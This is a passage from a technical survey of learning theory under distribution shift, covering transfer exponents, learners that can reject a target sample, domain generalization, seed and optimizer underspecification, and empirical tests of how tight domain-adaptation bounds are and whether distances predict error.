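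Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, define a measure with a direction. Write E_S(f) for the excess source risk of f, meaning its risk minus the lowest source risk in the class, and E_T(f) for the same quantity in the target. A number ρ > 0 is a transfer exponent from source to target if some constant C satisfies

E_T(f)^ρ ≤ C · E_S(f) for every f in the class.

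A smaller ρ means easier transfer. For the transfer from [0, 1] to [0, 0.1], ρ = 1 and C = 10. For the reverse transfer, from [0, 0.1] to [0, 1], no finite ρ works if the true threshold is at 0.1, because a model can have zero source risk and a large target risk. If the true threshold is at 0.05, however, the training data cover the point where the label changes, and the target risk is at most 1.9 times the source risk. The exponent therefore depends on where the true threshold lies, whereas the density ratio for the reverse transfer is infinite for any threshold.

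An exponent above 1 arises when source data become scarce near the decision boundary. Suppose the target is uniform on [0, 1], the source has density 2x on the same interval, and the true threshold is at 0. A threshold misplaced by 0.1 has a source risk of 0.01 and a target risk of 0.1. If it is misplaced by 0.01, the risks are 0.0001 and 0.01. The target risk is always the square root of the source risk, so ρ = 2, and no fixed multiple of the source risk bounds the target risk for every threshold. If the source and target are swapped, the target risk is the square of the source risk, so ρ = 1/2.

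The exponent also determines how useful source data are. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) gives n source examples an effective size of n^(1/ρ). With ρ = 2 and constants ignored, 10,000 source examples are about as useful as 100 target examples. When the exponent is below 1, as in the reversed example, source examples are more useful than target examples because more of the source data lie near the boundary. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that, up to constants, no learner given labelled data from both domains can do better in the worst case than one that knows which sample is more useful and uses only that sample.

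Their main results assume that the best source classifier is also the best target classifier. If it isn't, the error includes an unavoidable extra term, the excess target risk of the best source classifier. Checking this assumption or computing ρ requires target labels. The exponent also has to hold for every model in the class, including models that training would never produce.

### Letting the learner refuse

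Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learner reject the target sample. The learner receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and either returns a classifier or refuses. In the simplest version, one function in the class labels both domains perfectly. The learner must then meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

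- Soundness: if it accepts, the classifier's target risk is at most ε.
- Completeness: if the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, it accepts.

Threshold classifiers show how such a test can work. Suppose the source is uniform on [0, 1], the true threshold is 0.5, and the two training inputs nearest to it are 0.4995 and 0.5005, with different labels. Every threshold that fits the training data lies in the gap between these two inputs, so all the fitting classifiers agree outside it. The learner only needs to check how much of the target sample falls in the gap. If the target is uniform on [0, 0.1], no target inputs fall there, and the learner can accept even though the distance term is 0.9. If the target is concentrated around 0.5, the learner refuses.

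When the input has many dimensions, another method compares low-order moments, which are averages of products of a few coordinates. The learner refuses to predict if the moments of the target sample differ too much from those of the source distribution. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the source labels and predicts with the polynomial's sign. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if enough moments match, the average squared difference is nearly the same in both domains. A polynomial that fits the source labels well then also fits the target labels, provided two other polynomials closely bound the true labelling function from above and below.

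The main gain is in computation. A learner could already refuse whenever the HΔH-divergence was large, but nobody knows how to compute it efficiently, even for halfspaces (linear classifiers). For halfspaces through the origin, and inputs from a known, well-behaved distribution such as a Gaussian, the new algorithms take time polynomial in the dimension and in 1/ε. Other classes are harder, such as monotone functions of d binary inputs. Ordinary learning of these functions takes roughly 2^√d steps at a fixed accuracy, but any learner that can refuse in this way needs a number of steps exponential in d.

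Allowing a learner to refuse doesn't remove the joint error, λ. When no function labels both domains perfectly, Klivans and colleagues can guarantee only that the target risk is at most a constant times λ, plus ε, and they prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. When the whole target lies in the top 5% of the source, λ is at most 0.10, and refusing can protect against a bad classifier. When source and target inputs alternate across the whole range, λ may be close to 1, which makes the guarantee vacuous, and the learner may accept a classifier that is wrong on every target input.

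A learner can also satisfy both conditions and still be of little use, because completeness only requires it to accept when the inputs haven't shifted at all. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that the first algorithms could refuse after a tiny shift, and gives versions that must accept mild shifts. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024) develops learners meant to accept whenever the shift is harmless. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to regression and to neural networks of any constant depth with smooth enough activation functions. For one hidden layer of sigmoid units, the algorithm runs in polynomial time if the training inputs are bounded and polynomials of them don't have heavy tails.

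Efficient learning requires conditions on the source distribution. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compares learners that can refuse a whole target sample with PQ learners, which can refuse individual inputs. A PQ learner may refuse at most a share ε of source inputs, and the probability that it accepts a target input and misclassifies it must also be at most ε. The paper shows how to turn any efficient learner of the first kind into an efficient PQ learner when neither assumes anything about the source distribution.

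The conversion relies on the original learner's refusals being evidence that the two samples differ. Each refusal can be used to build a rule that predicts a single input's domain slightly better than chance, and combining many such rules divides the input space into regions. The PQ learner uses the original learner's classifier in regions where that learner accepts, and refuses to predict where target inputs vastly outnumber source inputs. In regions where source inputs vastly outnumber target inputs, the prediction hardly matters because few target inputs fall there.

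Earlier work showed that PQ learning of halfspaces is at least as hard as learning DNF formulas ("or" combinations of "and" conditions), for which nobody has found an efficient algorithm. Because of the equivalence, the same barrier applies to learners that refuse whole samples. Klivans, Patel and colleagues avoid this barrier for halfspaces by letting the learner ask for the labels of inputs it chooses, before it sees the target. In a hospital, this would require a pathologist to label images that the learner had made up.

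### Learning from many domains

Using more source domains is another way to avoid the impossibility. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, treat domains much as ordinary learning theory treats examples. A fixed distribution generates domains at random, and the learner gets data from n of them. Future domains come from the same distribution, but the learner has no data from them. It should have a risk of at most τ on all but a small fraction γ of future domains.

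The key assumption is that one model in the class has a risk somewhat below τ on every domain, much as a small joint error requires one model that does well on two domains. The learner picks the model with the lowest worst-case risk over the n observed domains. Minimizing the average risk instead can fail to meet the target τ on many domains. For example, if one model has a risk of 0.3 on every domain and another has a risk of 0 on half of them and 0.5 on the rest, the second has the lower average, 0.25, but misses a target of τ = 0.3 on half of the domains.

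The number of domains needed depends on the domain shattering dimension. For a margin α, a set of domains is shattered if, for every way of dividing it into two groups, some model in the class has a risk below τ − α on every domain in one group and above τ on every domain in the other. The dimension D is the size of the largest shattered set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of future domains on which the learner's risk exceeds τ is at most of order

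(D log² n + log(1/δ)) / n.

This assumes that the best model beats τ by α plus a small allowance for error in measuring risks. Dwork and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches up to logarithmic factors, after adding a few domains to the family and making the risk target slightly stricter. The dimension is at most of order V log(1/α), where V is the VC dimension, and it can be far smaller. The dimension is 1 if all domains are close to one another in a modified version of the H-divergence.

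This approach needs many domains. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it requires about 200 hospitals when D = 10 and γ = 0.05. The tumour dataset has three training hospitals, and even with D = 1 and δ = 0.05 the quantity (D + ln(1/δ))/n is 1.3, which is too large to give a useful guarantee about a fourth. The hospitals would also have to be random draws from the population in which the model will be used. Even then, the guarantee would cover only a share of future hospitals, and no particular hospital could use it to determine whether it is among the exceptions.

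## Why does the bound ignore which model training picks?

The impossibility results above come from missing information about the target, and they apply to every learner. Distance-based bounds have a further weakness that remains even when one model labels both domains perfectly: two trained models can get the same ceiling although their target risks are far apart. The argument has four steps:

1. The distance term depends only on the two input distributions and the model class.
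2. The joint error depends only on the two domains and the model class.
3. Two training runs that reach the same source risk therefore get the same bound.
4. Their target risks can still differ.

If all four steps hold, the bound gives no reason to prefer one run to the other, or one optimizer to another.

### How far the steps hold

In the proof by Ben-David and colleagues, the distance term was already the same for every model in the class, and Zou and colleagues call a later version of the bound "model-agnostic".

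The distance varies from one training run to another only when it is measured on features that the network has learned, as in domain-adversarial training. But the joint error then varies too, as in the example by Zhao and colleagues.

For the network as a whole, the joint error is a minimum over every model in the class, so no training run can change it. Zou and colleagues leave this term out of their version of the bound, which is safe only if some model in the class has near-zero risk in both domains.

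Real networks rarely have the same source risk, but source risk is the only term in the bound that changes between runs. If two networks' source risks differ by one percentage point, their bounds also differ by one point, even if their target risks differ by fifty.

The last step only says that target risks can differ, so a single example is enough to prove it.

### Ten cells

Consider an example in which the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into ten equal cells. Source inputs are uniform on the odd cells (0 to 0.1, 0.2 to 0.3, and so on), and target inputs are uniform on the even cells. In both domains, the true label is 1 above 0.5 and 0 below it.

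Suppose the class consists of threshold classifiers, any two of which disagree on an interval. Source and target cells alternate, so the probabilities that the two domains assign to any interval differ by at most 0.2, the probability of one cell. The distance term is therefore 0.2. The joint error is 0 because a threshold at 0.5 classifies every point correctly.

The source has no inputs between 0.5 and 0.6, so every threshold in that range fits the source perfectly. Three reasonable training rules pick three different ones:

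| Training rule | Threshold | Source risk | Target risk | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest threshold that fits | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Maximum margin (halfway between the nearest inputs with different labels) | 0.55 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Highest threshold that fits | 0.60 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The bound is correct for all three and exact for the last one. It doesn't distinguish between them.

If we enlarge the class to all 1,024 ways of labeling each cell 0 or 1, it includes a model that outputs 1 on the odd cells and 0 on the even cells, and another that outputs 0 everywhere. These two models disagree on every source input and on no target input, so the distance term is 1 and the bound is vacuous. Training may still return the same threshold as before. A model that switches from 0 to 1 at 0.6 still has a target risk of 0.2, but its bound has risen from 0.2 to 1 because of models that training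 didn't choose.

The source data fix the labels of five cells and leave the other five free, so 32 models in the larger class have zero source risk. Their target risks range from 0 to 1. A rule that picks one of the 32 at random has an average target risk of 0.5. A rule that picks a model with the fewest label changes can only return one whose label switches at 0.5 or 0.6, so its target risk is at most 0.2. The bound is 1 under both rules.

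### A weight that never moves

A second example shows the effect of the starting point in gradient descent. Inputs have two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is x₁ + x₂. The model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the loss is the squared error. In the source, x₁ has mean 0 and variance 1, while x₂ is always 0, so the source risk is (w₁ − 1)², which doesn't depend on w₂.

Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights as follows:

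w₁ ← w₁ − 2η(w₁ − 1),  w₂ ← w₂.

With η = 0.25, the gap between w₁ and 1 halves at every step. The gradient for w₂ is zero, so w₂ keeps its initial value. For every b, training from (0, b) converges to (1, b), which has zero source risk.

In the target, x₁ has the same distribution as before, but x₂ now varies independently, with mean 0 and variance 4. The target risk of the trained model is

R_T = 4(b − 1)².

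Starting at b = 0 gives a target risk of 4, b = 1 gives 0, and b = 3 gives 16. The HΔH-divergence doesn't cover squared loss, so the bound uses the discrepancy distance, which does. If each weight is restricted to values between −3 and 3, the discrepancy is 4 times the square of the largest possible difference in w₂, or 4 × 6² = 144. The true rule is in the class and has zero risk in both domains, so the bound is the source risk plus the discrepancy. The source risk is zero in all three runs, so the bound is 144 for each.

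Changing the training procedure also changes the target risk. A very small penalty on large weights slowly pulls w₂ to 0 from any starting point, so the target risk ends near 4. Pretraining on data in which x₂ varies could instead bring w₂ close to 1 before the source training begins, leaving the target risk near 0. General formulas describe how gradient descent behaves under a shift for linear models with squared loss, and this example is one of the simplest cases.

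*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) shows the same effect in a standard epidemic model. The model's two parameters are β, the rate at which infected people transmit the disease, and D, the average number of days they stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 2.5 and β = 0.2 with D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.1 a day. But the first epidemic peaks with about 2% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 15%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the initial value of D.

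Their paper also analyses a simple neural network with random, untrained weights in its first layer. As the network and the training set grow, networks with any two random draws of these weights reach the same source risk. But a small shift of the inputs can roughly triple the risk of one network while barely affecting the other. The two domains are the same for both networks, so the bound is also the same.

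### Changing only the random seed

D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out source data. They distinguish this from a conflict between the domains, such as a training set in which the best predictor has to rely on a misleading cue. Such a conflict should give identically trained models the same defects, whereas under underspecification their defects differ.

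In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) started from BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large body of text, and trained it further on MNLI 100 times. MNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs, and the model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

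The 100 models' accuracy on held-out MNLI pairs ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. The team then tested them on HANS, a dataset of sentence pairs on which simple shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19%, while guessing would give 50%. If these pairs are the target domain, the models' class-wide bounds differ by only about one percentage point, while their target risks differ by up to 66.

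Performance was fairly consistent across seeds on five of the six main categories in HANS. Training also reliably picked a model that did badly on passive sentences, where "the senators were helped by the managers" doesn't imply "the senators helped the managers". All 100 models scored between 0% and 4% on these sentences.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many equally attractive minima, so a small difference in starting weights or data order decides which one training reaches. A 2022 follow-up by Juneja and colleagues on the same 100 models supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), it found that the models that handled word-overlap pairs relatively well and those that used the shortcut lie in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

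D'Amour and colleagues found similar but mostly smaller effects in image recognition. They trained ResNet-50, a standard network, 50 times on ImageNet photos with different random seeds. Accuracy on ordinary test photos was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies it was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a network's accuracy on the ordinary photos poorly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the standard deviation was only 0.2 points.

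They also trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting weights in the last stage of training. For two of these models, they compared the predicted probabilities with how often disease was present. The two models were almost equally well calibrated on the four camera types in the training data, but their calibration clearly differed on a fifth type that was not in the training data.

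### Real differences and test-set noise

Some of the spread between runs is noise. A test set is a finite sample, so two networks with the same risk will usually get slightly different scores. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) separated this noise from real differences. He trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos, then split the test set in half and picked the quarter of runs that did best on one half. On the other half, these runs were only 0.02 percentage points better than average.

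Jordan then estimated how much risk really varies between runs. If errors on different test images were independent, total scores would still vary between runs by a predictable amount. Any variance beyond that indicates real differences in risk. For the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, the observed standard deviation was 0.149 points, and independent errors would give 0.145. Subtracting the variances leaves a real standard deviation of only about 0.03.

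Jordan applied the method to 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet. The real standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary test photos and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same kinds of object. Source risk was nearly equal across runs, while target risk varied about seven times as much. The variation on drawings is still small in absolute terms. Among 50 runs, one would expect some pair to differ by more than one point. Jordan does not settle the cause, but training on photos may leave some of the network's behaviour on drawings undetermined, like w₂ in the example above.

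Later studies show both large and small effects. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) adapts a speech-recognition model six times, each with a different random seed. The runs' word error rates differ by at most 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those used in training, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. All six runs start from the same weights, so the variation comes mainly from the order of the data and from dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

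*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) found steadier results on grammar tests, which check whether a language model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. Across more than 3,000 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training set-up, the median gap between the best and worst of three seeds was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was about 0.16 or more in a tenth of the combinations, and it tended to be larger for phenomena with lower overall accuracy. With only three seeds, rare bad runs would be easy to miss.

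Larger models may vary less between training runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much the next-word probabilities of identically trained models differ. Late in training, the larger models became more alike again, while the smaller ones never did. Agreement was weaker on rare words than on common ones, which fits the idea that training leaves more to chance where data are scarce, though the study did not test a new domain. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues found no consistent benefit from scale. A larger image model, pretrained on 300 million images, varied less than ResNet-50 on pixelated photos but more on low-contrast ones and on ObjectNet.

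### Changing the optimizer

Unlike the differences between seeds, the choice of optimizer is deliberate. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Naganuma, Ahuja et al., 2022) compared five optimizers on ten image and text datasets, using over 20,000 trained models. Three were versions of stochastic gradient descent, which applies one learning rate to all weights. The other two, Adam and RMSProp, are adaptive, meaning they scale each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients.

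The team grouped the models by source accuracy and compared Adam with momentum SGD, which carries over part of the previous step. Among models with high source accuracy, momentum SGD had better target accuracy on 11 of 12 tasks. The groups were fairly broad, so models in the same group could still differ somewhat in source risk. The best target score from any non-adaptive optimizer was also higher than the best from any adaptive one on 10 of the 12 tasks, but the margins varied widely. The best scores were 60.1% and 46.8% on a dataset of toxic online comments, and 89.6% and 89.3% on PACS, which mixes photos with paintings and sketches.

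The result reversed on Colored MNIST. A digit's colour predicts its label in the training images, but the relationship is the other way round in the target images. With a small network, plain SGD learned to use the colour and reached at best 34.0% on the target, while Adam reached 73.9%. Naganuma and colleagues attribute this to Adam overfitting the training images instead of learning the colour rule. With a larger network, Adam had no advantage. The better optimizer therefore depends on the shift, so the study doesn't justify a general preference for SGD.

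The comparison also depends on tuning. When Adam's ε setting is very large, Adam behaves like SGD with momentum. Naganuma and colleagues kept ε in a range where Adam stays adaptive, so their results describe Adam as people normally use it. Their main experiments also leave out newer optimizers.

The optimizer Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix rather than as separate numbers. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), SGD learns features one after another, starting with the strongest, while Muon learns them all at the same rate. In one of the paper's experiments, a small transformer extrapolates to new but related data when trained with SGD but not when trained with Muon.

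*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) connects a language model trained with AdamW to one trained with Muon by a path through weight space. Along the path, the loss on the training domain stays close to the value interpolated between the losses at the two ends. On text from other domains, the loss falls below the interpolated value. Some models on the path may therefore do better on new domains than the ends suggest, though not necessarily better than the better end. All models on the path belong to the same class, so the distance term is the same for each of them.

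### The case for a worst-case bound

One defense of a distance-based bound is that it is meant to cover every model in the class, so it needs no analysis of the optimizer and still holds if someone retrains the model with different settings. In the ten-cell example with threshold classifiers, 0.2 is the smallest ceiling that holds for every threshold that fits the source, because a lower one would be wrong for the threshold at 0.6.

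The worst case can also occur in practice. At least one of the 100 BERT models got every subject–object swap wrong, so the ceiling of 1 was exact for that model and that kind of sentence. A developer who trains once and cannot test on the target cannot know which of the 100 models theirs resembles.

However, the four-step argument still holds under this defence. A number that holds for every model in the class can't show that SGD will do better than Adam on a given shift, or explain why a particular network does well when the bound is vacuous. The bound's usefulness also depends on which functions the class contains. With thresholds, a sensible rule might return the worst-case model, but when cells can be labelled freely, the worst-case model gets every target cell wrong, and a rule that prefers few label changes would never return it. Ruling out such models requires an assumption about training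 or a measurement of the trained model.

A bound can cover the worst case without giving every model the same ceiling on target risk. In the two-coordinate example, the source data don't determine the correct weight on x₂, so a cautious bound should allow any value from −3 to 3. The highest possible target risk for a model with weight b is then 36 if b = 0, 64 if b = 1 and 144 if b = 3. The class-wide bound gives 144 to all three. The separate ceilings are just as safe and never higher, but they don't rank the models correctly, because the model with b = 0 has the lowest ceiling while the model with b = 1 has the lowest target risk.

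## How tight are the bounds on real networks, and do distances predict error?

An upper bound on error that holds for every model may be too loose to use, but it may still rank hospitals or models correctly by their error. Tightness and ranking accuracy therefore need separate tests.

Tightness concerns a bound's value, especially whether the bound is vacuous. Prediction concerns whether a higher bound or a larger distance goes with a higher target risk. Suppose a classifier has target risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 at three hospitals, and a bound gives 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6. All three values exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, but it ranks the hospitals correctly. A bound of 0.4 at all three would be informative about each hospital's risk but useless for ranking them.

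A distance can be tested as a predictor of error across target domains or across models. In the first case, the model is fixed and the distance changes with each target. In the second, the source and target domains are fixed, so a distance defined over the whole hypothesis class is the same for every model.

### Computing the bounds

Researchers have published many distance-based bounds but rarely computed them. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, surveyed 25 bounds and found that none of the original papers had computed its own bound in full. They counted 22 that contain a term nobody can estimate without target labels, usually some version of the joint error. They judged 16 too hard to compute for neural networks, in most cases because of a supremum over the model class.

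They then computed four bounds under conditions chosen to be favourable. Both of their tasks satisfy covariate shift and overlap, which means that every input the target can produce can also occur in the source. All four bounds rely on PAC-Bayes analysis, which limits the average risk of networks drawn at random from a distribution over weights. The user fixes one such distribution, the prior π, without looking at the data that will later go into the bound. Training then determines a second one, the posterior ρ. For a single domain, with probability at least 1 − δ,

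average risk ≤ (1/γ) · average empirical risk + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)m),

where m is the number of examples and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. The VC dimension has disappeared. In its place is the KL divergence between prior and posterior, which grows as training moves the weights away from the centre of the prior. Unlike the class-wide sampling terms, this one changes with the training run.

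The four bounds handle the shift between domains differently:

| Bound | How it accounts for the shift | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | weights each source example by the density ratio p_T(x)/p_S(x), and multiplies the sampling term by the largest ratio, β | overlap and known ratios |
| Multiplicative | multiplies both a source error term and part of the sampling term by β | overlap and a known β |
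| Additive | adds the change between domains in how often two random networks disagree, plus the change in how often both are wrong | target labels |
| MMD | adds the maximum mean discrepancy, an integral probability metric over smooth functions | a loss that is smooth enough as a function of the input |

The first task mixes MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with MNIST-M, which blends the same digits with patches of photographs. MNIST-M supplies one twelfth of the zeros in the source, two twelfths of the ones, and so on, and the remaining images form the target. The network must separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. In the second task, the source combines the chest X-ray collection CheXpert with 20% of another, ChestX-ray14. The rest of ChestX-ray14 is the target, and the network must recognize X-rays labelled "No Finding". The source has 246,072 images, 2.7 times as many as the target's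 89,696. The target has four times as many ChestX-ray14 images as the source, so β is about 11, as it is for the digits.

Breitholtz and Johansson trained three kinds of network, including the large image network ResNet50, with five random seeds each. When the priors used no training data, all four bounds were vacuous on both tasks.

Some bounds became informative with a data-dependent prior. This method trains a network for one pass over part of the source data, for example 30%, and centres the prior on the resulting weights. It then continues training on all the source data for up to five passes and centres the posterior on the final weights. The bound remains valid because it uses only the examples that played no part in choosing the prior. The KL divergence is much smaller because the prior is already close to the trained network.

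A calculation with the X-ray figures shows why this matters so much under a shift. Setting aside 30% of the source leaves about 172,250 images. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, a KL divergence of 780 adds 0.009 to the single-domain bound, and a divergence of 10,000 adds 0.12. Importance weighting multiplies these added terms by 11, to 0.10 and 1.28. The larger term would be tolerable without a shift, but at 1.28 it makes the bound vacuous.

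The additive bound was the tightest on both tasks, and the importance weighting bound was nearly as tight. But the additive bound contains a term that Breitholtz and Johansson could compute only because they had the target labels, and that term was sometimes a large part of the total. Importance weighting needed no target labels, but it did need exact density ratios, which they knew because they had mixed the domains themselves. A hospital would have to estimate the ratios, and a small error could change the bound considerably. The MMD bound does not need the ratios, but early in training the distance between the raw images made up most of the bound, and no choice of weights can reduce that distance.

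Overlap is also a strong assumption. Breitholtz and Johansson point out that it plainly fails in a common benchmark, where networks train on photographs of house numbers and are tested on handwritten digits. Even the informative bounds apply to the average error of randomly perturbed networks, not to the error of the single network a clinic would install.

Even a valid bound below 1 may not help with decisions about training. The bound and the target error generally reached their lowest values at different points in training, because the KL divergence kept growing. Across architectures, lower bounds tended to go with better networks, but Breitholtz and Johansson call that evidence inconclusive. They conjecture that the tightest bounds will be "coupled to the training procedure".

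### Predicting which shifts do most damage

A distance can help predict which targets will be harder even when it gives no useful upper bound on error. Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020) tested this on language data in *Domain Divergences*. They compared 12 measures over 130 source-target pairs in three tasks: labelling parts of speech, finding names of people and organizations, and classifying the sentiment of reviews. For each pair, they trained DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on the source and recorded how much its performance dropped on the target. They then correlated the drops with each measure.

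| Measure | Parts of speech | Names | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain classifier | 0.477 | 0.426 | 0.538 |
| Jensen–Shannon, on word frequencies | 0.407 | 0.484 | 0.709 |
| Rényi, on word frequencies | 0.392 | 0.382 | 0.716 |
| MMD (rational quadratic kernel) | 0.248 | 0.495 | 0.614 |
| Cosine distance | 0.018 | 0.223 | −0.012 |

Most of the measures passed this test to some degree. No measure was best on all three tasks, and cosine distance, popular in language research, was nearly useless on two of them. Simple comparisons of word frequencies did about as well as measures computed from DistilBERT's internal features. For part-of-speech tagging, Kashyap and colleagues connect this result to earlier evidence that taggers mostly fail on words that were not in their training data.

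These are moderate correlations. If they are ordinary linear ones, even 0.716 leaves about half of the variation in performance drops unexplained, and 0.477 leaves more than three quarters. The 130 pairings are also not independent, because they reuse the same eight datasets for each of the first two tasks and five for sentiment. Kashyap and colleagues add that most of the measures they checked separated the datasets poorly, so treating each dataset as its own domain may be a mistake. Differences in label frequency could also affect the results.

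A correlation means only that larger distances tend to go with larger drops in accuracy. To be useful in practice, a distance has to give an estimate of accuracy on a new target. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) attempted this harder task in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*. They measured several distances between the features that ImageNet-trained networks produce for ordinary test photos and for altered ones. They then fitted a regression that converts a distance into a loss of accuracy, using synthetic alterations such as added noise, and applied it to natural shifts: a re-collected test set, video frames, artistic renditions and sketches. Average accuracy on the natural shifts was 23 percentage points lower than on the original photos.

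The distances carried over to kinds of synthetic alteration that the regression had not used, but not to the natural shifts. There, a cruder method did better, which was to take the network's average confidence in its own answers as the estimate of its accuracy. Networks tend to be overconfident, so Guillory and colleagues proposed using the change in confidence instead:

difference of confidences = average confidence on the source − average confidence on the target.

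Suppose a network classifies 76% of source images correctly with an average confidence of 80%, and its average confidence falls to 65% on the target. Subtracting the 15-point drop from the source accuracy gives an estimated target accuracy of 61%, whereas using the target confidence itself as the estimate would give 65%. A regression on this difference of confidences predicted accuracy under natural shifts with 46% less error than the other methods.

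This estimate has no guarantee. In the impossibility construction of Ben-David and colleagues, a network's confidence is the same under both possible labellings of the target, although its risks under the two labellings add up to 1. Like estimators based on disagreement between networks, however, the confidence method has the advantage of measuring the trained network.

### Predicting which models do well

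A distance can only help compare models on one pair of domains if it varies from model to model. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab met this condition in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (2021) by measuring the distance in each network's own features. They trained about 12,000 image classifiers by minimizing the training loss in the ordinary way, using RotatedMNIST (digits turned to various angles), VLCS (photos from four collections) and PACS. For each choice of training domains, they drew 100 random settings of learning rate, batch size and similar options. They used half of the target data to compute the measures and the other half to estimate target error.

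The estimated bounds were loose mainly because the distance term was large. The joint error in the features was small, so a single classifier on the features could have worked well on both domains. But a domain classifier could still distinguish the two domains' features, as it could by using the colour cast in the hospital example.

Vedantam and colleagues scored each measure by its rank correlation with target error, which is 1 if the measure ranks the networks perfectly and 0 if there is no relationship. Tighter bounds did not necessarily predict error better. One version of the bound came very close to the actual error on RotatedMNIST, but its rank correlation there was only 0.422, compared with 0.567 on VLCS.

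Even these figures include the joint error, which requires target labels. Without it, one version's rank correlation, averaged over all conditions, fell from 0.496 to 0.136. Source error alone reached 0.712, so adding an estimated distance to it, as the bound does, made the ranking much worse.

The table below compares three ways to use each measure and shows that the distance does carry some information. The second column combines the measure with source error, using one formula for all datasets. For the third column, Vedantam and colleagues refitted the formula for each environment (each combination of domains).

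| Measure | Alone | With source error, one formula | With source error, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0.712 | – | – |
| H-divergence | 0.151 | 0.360 | 0.753 |
| HΔH-divergence | 0.154 | 0.336 | 0.772 |
| MMD (Gaussian kernel) | 0.283 | 0.560 | 0.829 |
| Sensitivity of outputs to inputs | 0.420 | 0.762 | 0.834 |
| Entropy of predictions on the target | 0.734 | 0.777 | 0.812 |

Refitting the formula for each target lets both divergences improve on predictions from source error alone. But refitting needs labelled results from that target, and a single formula for all targets predicts error less accurately than ignoring the distance. The bound is even less flexible because it fixes the weight of the distance in advance.

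Entropy, the best single measure, is high when a network spreads its probability over many answers. Its advantage came from RotatedMNIST, where it scored 0.853 and source error scored 0.744. Source error predicted better on VLCS and PACS. For networks trained on digits rotated by 30 to 75 degrees, source error gives the same forecast for targets at 0 and 15 degrees, but the networks were more confident at 15 degrees, where they also did better.

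### Accuracy on the line

Averaged over all conditions, source error was one of the two best single predictors in that study, and on some shifts it is almost the only one needed. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. When each model's source accuracy was plotted against its target accuracy, the points fell close to a straight line on many shifts.

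The line appears most clearly after a probit transform, which replaces an accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2, which stretches the scale near 100%. On this scale, Miller and colleagues found that a line explains 99.7% of the variation in target accuracy (R²) for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a re-collected version, 99.6% for 219 ImageNet models on a similar re-collection, and 98.4% for 162 models that classify satellite images from later years.

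In the experiments on the re-collected CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, optimization settings, training length or amount of training data moved it along the same line, so models with better source accuracy were also more accurate on the target. The line usually lay below the diagonal, meaning that accuracy fell for nearly every model, but by a predictable amount.

The same paper reports exceptions. Adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images broke the pattern. For photos from wildlife cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch, whose fit was much weaker (R² of 0.536). The clearest exception was the tumour data from five hospitals, where models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals had accuracies from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this spread, so random seeds were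 not the only cause. Strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, reduced but did not eliminate it.

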